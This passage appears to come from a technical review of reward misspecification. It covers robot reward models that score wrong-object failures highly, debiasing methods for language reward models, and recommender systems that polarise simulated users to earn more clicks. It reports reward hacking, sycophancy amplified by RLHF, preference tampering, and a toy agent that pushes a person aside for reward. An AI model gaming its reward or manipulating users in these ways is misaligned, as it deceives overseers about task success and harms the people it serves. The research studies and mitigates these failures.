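Luo and colleagues also rescored old recordings under different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, every score fell nearly to zero, so Robometer distinguished between kinds of task. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged .75 and attempts that opened the top one averaged .60. The scores reflected whether a drawer was opening but hardly depended on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake.

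The drawer's identity was therefore visible and relevant, but the reward model failed to use it, just as the wide model failed to use the vase in the mug example. Luo and colleagues recommend training data in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) uses a related approach, training Robometer further on counterfactual recordings and varying only their source and number.

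These findings qualify a claim by Lee and colleagues, who found on three simulated tasks that reward models with smaller errors on held-out recordings produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The two results are compatible, since policies in the drawer task did become more successful. Average accuracy may well predict the success rate, but not what else training will make more common.

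### Which outcomes grow

The explanation rests on a formula for training with a penalty on drifting from the starting policy. If β is the weight of that penalty and r is an attempt's reward, the best policy under the combined objective makes each possible attempt more or less likely according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

A smaller β means stronger optimisation. When optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all attempts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) had used the same condition to explain why chatbots trained on human preferences come to agree more with users' false beliefs.

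On the drawer task, Robometer gave the starting policy's attempts an average score of .32. Successes averaged .64 and wrong-object failures .61, so the other failures must have averaged about .18. Successes and wrong-object failures both scored far above the overall average, so training should make both more common, even though successes scored slightly higher.

Suppose, for illustration, that β = 0.5 and every attempt received exactly the average score for its outcome. The formula then multiplies successes by e^1.28 = 3.60, wrong-object failures by e^1.22 = 3.39 and other failures by e^0.36 = 1.43. After rescaling so that the shares add up to 100 per cent, successes rise from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-object failures from 14 to 23 per cent, while other failures fall from 69 to 47 per cent.

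Luo and colleagues did this calculation with the actual scores, choosing β to match the gain in reward during training. For eight Robometer runs, it predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, while the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. The underestimate for wrong-object failures is unsurprising because the formula can only redistribute probability among things the starting policy already does, whereas training can also produce new behaviour.

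Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In a second set-up, Luo and colleagues froze the policy, which generates movements from random noise, and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, while the mean Robometer score rose from .30 to .79. This is the more familiar kind of reward hacking, and the same formula accounts for it, because the highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures.

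### Predictions on a stacking task

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could make predictions before training. In their task, the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, sits nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by position rather than colour, so it sometimes stacked the decoy instead of the target. The researchers predicted that training would make it stack the decoy more often only if decoy stacks scored higher on average than target stacks.

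| Position of target, colour of decoy | Mean score, decoy stacks | Mean score, target stacks | Mean score, all attempts | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, near-red | .67 | .55 | .33 | growth | 20% → **69%** |
| Second, near-red | .52 | .73 | .34 | no growth | 18% → 0% |
| First, near-red or blue | .45 | .67 | .30 | no growth | 18% → 0% |

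All three predictions held. In the first arrangement, training on true success eliminated the decoy stacks, so the reward model had caused their increase. Swapping the two cubes turned the reward from harmful to useful, because Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position.

Applying the rule takes more judgement than the formula alone would indicate. Decoy stacks scored above the average of all attempts in all three arrangements, so the comparison that worked for drawers would have predicted growth in all three, when it occurred in only one. Comparing decoy stacks with target stacks gave the right answer, but that comparison was used only because somebody had noticed how the policy chose its cube. In the third arrangement, considering the near-red decoy separately would also have led to a wrong prediction, because the policy made one choice of position for both colours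 and the scores therefore had to be pooled.

Even so, a developer can use the rule to run a small test before training. The developer runs one round of attempts with the starting policy, labels the outcomes, scores them and checks whether the wrong-object failures score higher than whatever they compete with. This took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a training run, which is few enough for a person to label by watching the videos. The test predicted correctly in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues updated the whole action-generating network, and seven of those predictions came before training. On videos of the real arm, Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average score of .59, compared with .10 for all trials, so the test would have flagged the problem there too.

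### Putting the other objects back

The wrong-object failures earned their high scores by moving something the instruction didn't mention. Luo and colleagues removed that source of reward by counterfactual scoring, which means scoring an attempt as if the robot had left certain things alone. Researchers have applied the same idea to recommender systems, with users' preferences in place of drawers. For the robot, the procedure works as follows:

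1. When an attempt ends, retrieve the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames.
2. In each state, return every object the instruction does not name to its starting pose. Leave the robot and the named objects where they were.
3. Render the camera images again.
4. Give the new images and the original instruction to the same Robometer model, and use its score as the reward.

If the robot pulled out the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still closed. The average score for such attempts fell from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27, while the average for successful attempts fell only slightly, from .64 to .61. On the stacking task, the average for decoy stacks fell from .67 to .01. The procedure uses no outcome labels and does not retrain the reward model.

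Policies trained on the re-rendered reward did about as well as those trained on the completion signal. Drawer successes rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had risen to 69 per cent, all three new runs ended with no decoy stacks, and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the real arm, wrong-object failures made up 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for the Robometer policies, and the success rate was about the same. The new policies' trials took place after the others instead of alternating with them, which slightly weakens the comparison.

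The improvement came from putting the objects back, not from rendering the scene a second time. When Luo and colleagues rendered the final scene again without moving anything back, decoy stacks rose from 26 of 128 attempts to between 47 and 91, and wrong-object failures on the drawer task rose from 72 to 133 of 512.

Another attempted fix, subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction, made the reward worse because it ranked wrong-object failures above successes. A small classifier trained on the simulator's outcome labels raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, but it needed hundreds of labelled attempts for this one task.

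Restricting the information a reward takes from video has helped in other work too. *GORDON* (2026) computes rewards from the identities and positions of objects. Changing the scene's colours did not affect these rewards but badly degraded a reward based on raw pixels. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), a simulated robot learned to open a microwave using a reward that tracked only the objects relevant to the task. Tracking every point in the scene instead made the reward noisier and slowed the robot's learning.

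### What the repaired reward cannot detect

The re-rendered reward has a blind spot for anything the robot does to unnamed objects, because the picture that reaches Robometer shows them where they started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first repair also held unmentioned attributes at their starting values, but it did so in the world, whereas re-rendering fixes them only in the picture and the robot can still change the real ones.

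The last column of the results table gives some evidence of whether policies exploited this. Counting only wrong-object failures would miss a robot that opens both the middle and upper drawers, since that counts as a success. The share of all attempts that opened the upper drawer rose by 4.7 points under the re-rendered reward and 5.0 under the completion signal. In both cases, roughly 3 of those points came from attempts that also succeeded.

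The completion signal is a good comparison because it has the same blind spot. It depends only on the middle drawer, so it neither rewards nor penalizes moving the upper drawer. The similar increases suggest that the re-rendered reward gives no extra incentive to disturb other objects, unlike the original Robometer reward, under which the increase was 15.7 points. The margins of error are about 4 points either way, so a small extra incentive could have gone unnoticed.

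The same figures show no sign of protection. The upper drawer opened more often after training than before under both rewards, probably because a policy that is better at pulling drawers open also catches the neighbouring one more often. Opening both drawers produces the same re-rendered images as opening only the middle one, apart from differences in how the arm moves. The reward would therefore not discourage opening the upper drawer, even if doing so caused damage.

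The drawer task is a lenient test of this blind spot because pulling out the upper drawer doesn't help to open the middle one. A harder test would place a fragile object where knocking it aside was quicker or more reliable than reaching round it. The re-rendered images would show the object intact and the drawer open, so training should favour knocking the object aside, just as the narrow model in the mug example favoured the short path. An informative experiment would compare the re-rendered reward with the original one and with a completion signal that includes a penalty for damage.

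Such a task might also produce strange images. If the robot pushed a box aside and reached through the space where it had stood, putting the box back in the image would show the arm passing through it. It is hard to guess how Robometer would score that. Some instructions also require moving objects they don't name, such as the plates stacked on top of a bowl the robot has to fetch.

The repair may not give up much protection, though. According to Liang and colleagues, Robometer did not learn to recognise safety-critical states in training, and it has no direct information about things like contact forces. On these two tasks, showing Robometer the other objects created opportunities for error without any evident benefit.

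### Paying nothing if anything else moves

A reward can instead detect the disturbance and penalize it. Luo and colleagues tried the bluntest version, in which the reward is Robometer's score if no unnamed object has moved by more than 1 mm, and zero otherwise. The starting policy succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts, but 85 of those successes moved another drawer by more than 1 mm and so earned zero. Training on this reward cut successes from 88 to 25.

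Wrong-object failures also fell, from 72 to 29, but mainly because the robot accomplished very little. In 458 of the 512 attempts, it neither completed the task nor pulled out the wrong drawer. The rule penalizes a harmless nudge as much as a fully opened drawer, so it gives the reward model a new relevant variable with the wrong weight. A threshold of 20 mm, or a penalty that grew with the distance, might have kept most of the successes while discouraging the robot from opening the wrong drawer. The result comes from one training run with one threshold, so it is evidence against that particular rule but provides little evidence about penalties for side effects in general.

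### Limits of the study

The main experiments cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward. RoboReward-8B and the published recipe were used only in the drawer study, on a single layout, and the real arm opened only drawers. Both tasks place a tempting alternative next to the target, and the upper drawer's head start makes it especially easy to pull. The size of the effect could be very different in an ordinary kitchen.

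The repair also depends on simulation. It requires the position of every object in every scored frame, a way to re-render the scene, and a decision about which objects the instruction names. Luo and colleagues trained all the policies in simulation and used the real arm only for testing. A robot learning directly in a kitchen would have to estimate the objects' positions from its cameras and edit the images, and mistakes in either step could introduce new errors into the reward.

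## Language reward models trained to ignore length and tone

Luo and colleagues could restore a drawer's position because the simulator stored it separately, and Hwang and colleagues could disturb one number in a robot's state without changing the other 18. A language reward model, however, receives a prompt and an answer as a single string of text. Length is a property of the whole answer, so a designer can't delete it without deleting content. A script could strip out bold type and headings, but flattery consists of ordinary words, many of which also carry information.

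Designers who want a reward model to ignore such features therefore have to change its training data, its training objective or its internal representation.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) change the training data. They distinguish two influences on a rater's choice: how well an answer meets the needs of the prompt, and "artifacts", properties of the answer that don't depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. If the winning answer is longer in 80 per cent of comparisons, a reward model can reach 80 per cent accuracy by always choosing the longer one. Ordinary comparisons can't always separate the two influences, for the same reason that the mug recordings couldn't separate delivery from brightness.

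The method adds comparisons that include off-topic answers. For each prompt, it takes the original winner and loser, plus a winner and a loser from each of two other prompts chosen at random. These six answers form 15 pairs, which get their labels from three rules:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the rater's original choice stands (1 pair).
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins (8 pairs).
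- If neither belongs to the prompt, the result is a tie (6 pairs).

Suppose every winner in the original data uses bold type and no loser does. Nine of the 15 pairs compare a bold answer with a plain one. The bold answer wins three of these, loses two and ties four, so bold type predicts the winner much less reliably than in the original data.

The augmentation raised a reward model's accuracy from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Liu, Xiong and colleagues also used direct preference optimization to train one policy with the ordinary reward model and another with the new one. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, the length-adjusted win rate was 33.5 per cent for the first policy and 52.5 per cent for the second. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which trains reward models on examples designed to fool them, also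 found the augmentation effective.

Even with the new pairs, a reward model could still learn to check whether each answer fits the prompt and prefer bold type only when both do. That rule gets all 15 labels right in the example above. Liu, Xiong and colleagues prove that their augmentation removes the influence of artifacts, but their proof assumes an artifact works the same way whatever the prompt, so it doesn't exclude this rule. This matters because a policy in training produces mostly on-topic answers, and the rule still favors bold type among those.

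### Penalising several shortcuts at once

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, change the training objective. Their method, PRISM, starts from a list of suspected shortcuts and measures each one in every answer. A program counts characters and calculates the share of distinct words, while GPT-4o rates qualities such as flattery and formality from 0 to 10. If A is the preferred answer, B the rejected one and f_j the measure of shortcut j, the loss is

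loss = −average of log σ(r(A) − r(B) − λ₁K) + λ₂ × Σ_j corr(r, f_j)²

K = Σ_j α_j × exp(−(f_j(A) − f_j(B))² / ω_j²)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The weights α_j add up to 1, and ω_j sets how large a difference in shortcut j must be to count. K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar length and tone, and close to 0 when they differ a lot. Subtracting it makes the reward model separate A and B by a wider margin when length and tone can't explain the choice. But λ₁ never exceeded 0.1, so this term widens the required margin by at most 0.1 points. The last term, which penalises any correlation between the rewards and each shortcut across a batch of answers, probably has a larger effect.

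PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 87.0 for the best other method built on the same language model and 83.6 for ordinary training. Its rewards barely correlated with length, tone or flattery, whereas an ordinary reward model's rewards correlated strongly with length. Ye and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of eight answers and, separately, to label data for direct preference optimization. Policies based on PRISM won more often against GPT-4 than those based on ordinary training or on RRM, and their answers were of moderate length.

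Results on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, are less reassuring. The better answer has the more attractive style in its easy pairs, and the worse answer does in its hard pairs. PRISM got 90.6 per cent of the easy pairs right but only 46.9 per cent of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. One rival without PRISM's penalties got 53.0 per cent of the hard pairs right. Style therefore still strongly affected which answer PRISM preferred, even though its scores were nearly uncorrelated with length and tone over the benchmark as a whole.

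The list of features is also puzzling because it includes GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness. If training also penalised correlations with those ratings, it discouraged the reward model from rewarding helpful answers.

### Splitting the internal representation

The third method doesn't need a list of shortcuts. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, start from the long list of numbers, h, that a language model computes from a prompt and an answer. An ordinary reward model calculates its score directly from h. Their method, CausalRM, works as follows:

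1. An encoder turns h into two shorter lists. The first, c, has 128 numbers and should contain whatever causes people's preferences. The second, n, has 512 numbers and should contain the rest.
2. A reward head calculates the score from c alone.
3. An adversary, a second small predictor, tries to work out from n which answer people preferred.
4. A decoder tries to rebuild h from c and n together, which stops the encoder from simply discarding information.

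The training objective combines these parts:

loss = L_pref + 0.001 × (I_c + I_n) + 0.001 × L_rec − 0.05 × L_adv

L_pref measures how poorly the model fits people's choices, I_c and I_n penalise the amount of information in each list, L_rec is the error in rebuilding h, and L_adv is the adversary's error. The adversary learns to make L_adv small. A gradient reversal layer between the adversary and the encoder flips the sign of the training signal, so the encoder learns to make L_adv large. Over time, n should lose everything that helps to predict preferences.

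This removes information about preferences from n, but it doesn't remove length from c. If longer answers are usually preferred in the training data, the adversary can use length to predict preferences from n, so training favors moving length out of n. The decoder still needs length to rebuild h, so training also favors putting it in c, where the reward head can use it. Only I_c counteracts this, by limiting how much information c can hold. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that c contains the true causes of people's preferences.

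The method nevertheless did well in their tests. On mathematics problems, they grouped answers by length and measured how much the average reward varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.03 for the full method, 0.13 without the adversary and 0.14 with a single compressed list in place of c and n.

To simulate flattery, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the winning answers in the training data and 20 per cent of the losing ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the winner 94 per cent of the time. In the test data, winners and losers were equally likely to have it. Training on this data instead of clean data lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points to 59.2 per cent, and CausalRM's by 1.7 points to 70.6 per cent. However, a fixed phrase is a much simpler cue than real flattery.

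Yang and colleagues also trained policies on mathematics problems with four kinds of reward model. GoalRM learns representations that help separate good answers from bad ones, and InfoRM uses a single compressed list.

| Reward model | Test pairs ranked correctly | Policy's correct answers, familiar test sets | Policy's correct answers, new test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
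| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | **70.1%** | **74.0%** | **89.6%** |

CausalRM produced the best policy, though its lead over GoalRM was small. InfoRM's accuracy on test pairs was only 4 points lower than CausalRM's, yet its policy gave far fewer correct answers. Accuracy on fixed pairs thus predicted policy quality poorly, as it did for Tien and colleagues' robots. In open-ended dialogue, another language model preferred the CausalRM policy's answer in 54.8 per cent of comparisons and the ordinary policy's answer in 12.1 per cent.

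### Five strong reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and the makers of several leading reward models selected their training data to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this had worked, using four models at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and one older model.

The test for length bias paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with right answers, some concise (171 words on average) and some padded (477 words). The older model favoured padded answers. Several of the newer ones had the opposite bias, apparently because removing the preference for long answers had overcorrected, and they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded right one.

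All five models also favoured confident wording. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy dropped by 22.6 per cent on average. To test for flattery, Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model got right without a hint, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer 24 to 63 per cent of the time.

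They tried to fix these biases with something close to an explicit mask inside the model. For length, they averaged the internal representations of padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, which they then removed from every representation h:

h_new = h − (p · h) × p

The corrections reduced the length and uncertainty biases and hardly affected general accuracy, which fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent with the length correction. They did not work for flattery, because any change that made the models agree less with users who were wrong also made them agree less with users who were right, or had some other drawback. The models apparently represent good and bad agreement along much the same direction.

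*HARVE* (2026) removes several directions at once from the layer that computes the score. It reports better resistance to 13 patterns of reward hacking across eight reward models, and its analyses suggest that reward hacking is better described as a structure with many dimensions than as isolated surface cues. Removing several directions may help with biases that one direction can't capture, but each extra direction could also carry something people want.

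### Rewarding headings in place of length

A reward model that is barred from using one feature can still use others correlated with it. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 1 point for every 200 words. Its designers bar it from using length and retrain it on the same comparisons. In those comparisons, every answer has one heading per 200 words, so the model can fit them just as well by giving 1 point per heading.

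| Answer | Words | Headings | Score using length | Score using headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 200 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Correct, long | 600 | 3 | **5** | 5 |
| Wrong, long | 600 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong, short, full of headings | 200 | 6 | 1 | **6** |

The first three answers resemble the training data, and both models score them identically. The fourth is new, and a policy trained on the second model will learn to produce it. The restriction has made the problem worse because adding headings is easier than writing another 400 words.

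A PRISM-style penalty on correlation with length would catch this case, since longer responses in the training data tend to have more headings. It would also penalise any good quality that increases with length, such as thoroughness.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, analyse leakage with a model of three features. The true reward is quality, but the reward model adds up length, confidence and quality, and the designers then remove length. If the policy trains with a penalty of weight β for drifting from its starting point, removing length changes the average of the other features by

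change in confidence = −cov(length, confidence) / β

change in quality = −cov(length, quality) / β

The covariances describe the starting policy's answers. Rewarding length also encouraged whatever usually came with length in those answers, and removing the reward for length removes that encouragement. If the policy's longer answers are usually better, removing the length reward lowers quality. If they contain more hedging, removing it makes the policy sound more confident.

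Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that overshoots or shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the testers know the true reward. The test answers may look identical in all three cases while the covariances in the policy's answers differ. The proof doesn't cover tests that use the starting policy's own answers, which testers can reweight to estimate what training would do. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias.

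They also saw what looks like such a shift in real training. They trained a small language model on the scores of one of the five audited reward models, minus a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word). With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. But the model's stated confidence in its answers to trivia questions rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while the share it got right fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Without the length penalty, training changed neither figure.

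Their explanation is that the penalty discouraged hedging, which the reward model already scored lower. This is plausible, but they didn't directly test whether the policy relied more on confident wording. The rise in confidence is also small compared with the fall in accuracy, and the fall could have other causes. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the 95 per cent interval for the lower trivia score runs from 29 to 52 per cent.

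### A correction that reversed the bias

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published correction that fits a smooth curve to reward as a function of answer length, then subtracts that curve from the rewards. Across answers to many prompts, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. A developer who checked only this figure would conclude that the length bias was gone.

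A policy learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so removing the correlation between length and score across all prompts can create a preference for short answers. Suppose one prompt asks for a simple fact and receives answers of 50 and 100 words, which both score 1 point. Another asks for an essay and receives answers of 250 and 300 words, which both score 3. A straight-line fit across all four answers gives 0.94 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line removes the overall correlation, but the shorter answer to each prompt now scores 0.47 points higher than the longer one, although the two were originally tied.

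To test whether this happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt and selected the one each reward model scored highest. The table shows the average correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt. "Direction removed" is the method of Fein and colleagues.

| Reward model | General prompts, uncorrected | General prompts, curve subtracted | General prompts, direction removed | Maths, uncorrected | Maths, curve subtracted |
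|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | **−0.099** | −0.011 | +0.030 | **+0.146** |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | +0.022 | **+0.112** |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | **−0.138** | +0.032 | −0.005 | **+0.134** |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | **−0.228** | +0.041 | −0.024 | **+0.074** |

Bold marks the cases where subtracting the curve left a stronger link with length than before. On general prompts, this happened with three of the four newer models, and all four ended up favouring shorter answers. On mathematics problems, it happened with all four, and they ended up favouring longer answers.

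The correction had a modest effect on the quality of the chosen answers. On general prompts, answers chosen by the corrected AllenAI and Skywork-Qwen-8B models won 48.7 and 48.2 per cent of comparisons with the uncorrected models' choices, while two other models improved slightly. The largest loss was on mathematics, where the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

Removing a direction worked better overall and improved the chosen answers on general prompts for four of the five models, but it did worse than subtracting the curve on the AllenAI model (46.2 per cent). Fein and Lamparth are authors of both papers, so the comparison favours their own method.

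These results also weaken some of the evidence for PRISM and CausalRM. PRISM calculates its penalty and its near-zero correlations over answers to different prompts, and Yang and colleagues' length groups mix answers to different problems. Neither measurement shows how much length matters when a policy compares several answers to one prompt.

### When the user asks for a short answer

Length is irrelevant to many requests, but it matters when a user asks for an answer in one sentence. A reward model that ignores length completely has a blind spot here, because it gives a one-sentence answer and a five-paragraph one the same score if their content is equally good. The penalty for drifting from the starting model may preserve that model's habit of following such instructions, but the reward does not reinforce it. Tone raises the same problem, since a user may want a formal letter to a court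 or a casual message to a friend.

There is some evidence of this drawback, although it concerns requests for long answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and colleagues (2025) on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer. Two ways of removing length bias, balancing the lengths in the training data and giving the reward model a separate length score, each more than doubled the failure rate on those prompts.

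RRM deals with the problem most directly, at least in principle. It defines artifacts as properties of the answer alone. Whether an answer is as short as the user requested also depends on the prompt, so it counts as part of the signal that the reward model should learn. The model can still learn it from the original comparisons, which stay in the training data. This also leaves the loophole described earlier, because a model that can learn "prefer short answers when the user asks for them" can also learn "prefer bold type when both answers are on topic".

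PRISM's mathematics allows a shortcut to depend on the prompt, but the method measures length simply by counting characters. Its penalty applies to the average relationship between length and reward, so a model could still reward long essays and short factual answers if the two effects cancelled out. Nothing in the method encourages this, however. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM benefits from knowing the shortcuts in advance, and a list of shortcuts doesn't specify when a feature such as length is relevant to quality.

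CausalRM does not treat such cases separately. Its representation, c, comes from both the prompt and the answer, so it could in theory record that an answer is too long for the request. Whether it does depends on how often the training data contains such requests, because the penalty on the information in c makes the encoder less likely to keep details that rarely affect people's choices. The length test can't show whether c records this, since a model that ignored every request for brevity would pass it.

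Fein and colleagues want length to make no difference between equally correct answers, so that padding alone never makes a reward model prefer a wrong answer. This goal is narrower than making the model ignore length altogether. It works for school mathematics, where a program can check the answer. For a request such as "explain this briefly", being brief is part of being correct, so someone has to decide what the user wanted before judging whether the model's preference for a shorter answer is a bias.

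## Simulations and field studies of recommender systems

A recommender system chooses posts, videos or articles for the same people many times a day, and what it shows them this week can affect what they like next week. If its reward is based on clicks, the system can increase that reward by finding things people already like, or by changing their tastes so that they click more.

Suppose a user clicks on half of all gardening videos and a fifth of all angry political ones, but after seeing ten angry videos acquires a taste for them and clicks on 80 per cent. Recommending 100 gardening videos gets 50 clicks. Recommending 100 angry videos gets 74, with 2 from the first ten and 72 from the other 90. The reward counts only clicks, not the user's tastes, but a system that plans far enough ahead will still change those tastes because doing so gets more clicks. Leaving a variable out of a reward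 removes the incentive to change it only if the variable doesn't affect anything the reward counts.

### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) calls this strategy user tampering and analyses it with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from the system's decisions, through the state of the world, to the reward. One chain of arrows leads from a recommendation to the user's preferences, then to later clicks, and then to the reward. Tampering requires such a chain, but it happens only if changing the preferences also raises the reward and the system learns to change them during training.

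Several proposed fixes for agents that tamper with their own reward functions hide a quantity from the agent and assume that it has no effect on what the agent observes. This assumption fails for recommenders, because they observe clicks, and clicks depend on users' preferences. To hide preferences, designers would have to remove every trace of past clicks, and the system could then no longer learn which recommendations succeed.

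Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to test whether a recommender would learn the strategy through training. The recommender shows a user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives reward for clicks. Each of the five simulated users has a separate probability of clicking on posts from each type of source. For the "strong left" user, these probabilities start at 40 per cent for left-wing posts and 10 per cent for the others. The simulation assumes that a post from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. The recommender is trained with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action and provably converges on the best policy for a problem like this.

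With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. By the second half these users had become more partisan, and the system showed them left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and the same pattern appeared with users who had not taken part in training. The system had no way to polarise centrist users, and mostly showed them what they already liked.

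A rough calculation shows how this can increase clicks. If the strong left user sees only left-wing posts, 30 posts get about 12 clicks. If ten right-wing posts are enough to bring the user to the 75 per cent limit, those ten get 1 click and the next 20 left-wing posts get 15, for a total of 16.

In the simulation, tampering earned only slightly more than a crude but safer policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly settled on tampering anyway. The small difference also suggests that a modest penalty might have changed the outcome.

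The strategy depends entirely on how the simulated users respond to opposing views. Kasirzadeh and Evans based that response on studies in which exposure to such views increased polarisation. But Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) report in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* that large field experiments have found both increases and decreases in polarisation. If opposing posts made users more moderate, showing right-wing posts to left-wing users would waste recommendations.

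### Calculating the reward as if tastes had not changed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to remove the incentive without deciding which tastes are good. They call part of the state "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical for a company to rank its users' beliefs at all. Training with a path-specific objective then works as follows:

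1. Divide the state into delicate variables and the rest.
2. Draw the causal diagram that connects actions, both parts of the state and the reward.
3. Choose a default way of acting, and estimate how the delicate variables would develop under it.
4. Calculate the reward that the agent's own actions would earn if the delicate variables took those default values.
5. Train the agent on that reward.

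For a recommender, this gives

score of a recommendation = reward(recommendation, preferences as they would be under the default)

In the video example, suppose the default leaves tastes unchanged. The 100 angry videos are then worth 20 clicks and the gardening videos are worth 50, so the system recommends gardening. This is counterfactual scoring, the same idea as returning drawers to their starting positions in the re-rendered robot reward.

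Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing directly but clears the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path for 10 points. The path-specific objective is calculated as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so the short path always counts as blocked and the best choice is the long one. If the designers had thought to include an 11-point penalty for pushing, the ordinary agent's choice would have scored −1 and the other agent's would have scored 1.

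The agent can still respond to changes it didn't seek. If the person has already fallen into the river, the calculation starts from that position and the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acts at random one time in ten. It sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path. It averaged 1.43 points, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty for pushing.

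The objective removes the agent's reason to push the person but doesn't discourage pushing. With these payoffs, pushing the person and then walking the long way round earns 1 point, the same as leaving the person alone. If the person dropped a coin worth half a point when pushed, the agent would push, because the coin isn't part of the delicate state.

### Tastes that still drift

Farquhar and colleagues then applied the method to a recommender simulation by Krueger and colleagues, which has ten user types and ten topics. Users who click on a recommendation visit more often, and users become more interested in the topics they see whether or not they click. A population of recommenders learns to predict clicks, and copies of the most successful ones periodically replace the least successful. This selection favours recommenders that have made their users more predictable.

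The researchers treated preferences, but not loyalty, as delicate, reasoning that a company may fairly win loyalty by giving good service. They calculated each recommender's success with preferences set to default values, which they estimated by freezing preferences at the start, by simulating a recommender that chose at random, or by assuming that each user's favourite topic became slightly more popular with every step. Over 100 runs, all three methods slowed the change in preferences by similar amounts, though simulating the random recommender worked slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

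Preferences still drifted. Even a random recommender caused some drift, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows each user the same few topics, which speeds up the drift even if the recommender gains nothing from the change. An older remedy keeps moving recommenders to different groups of users so that they don't benefit from the tastes they create. It reduced drift early on by slowing learning, but eventually increased it by making the recommenders more accurate.

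The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is "stable" in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, meaning that unintended changes to it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives careless handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people are already influenced from many directions. A single counterexample can show that a variable isn't stable, but proving that it is seems much harder.

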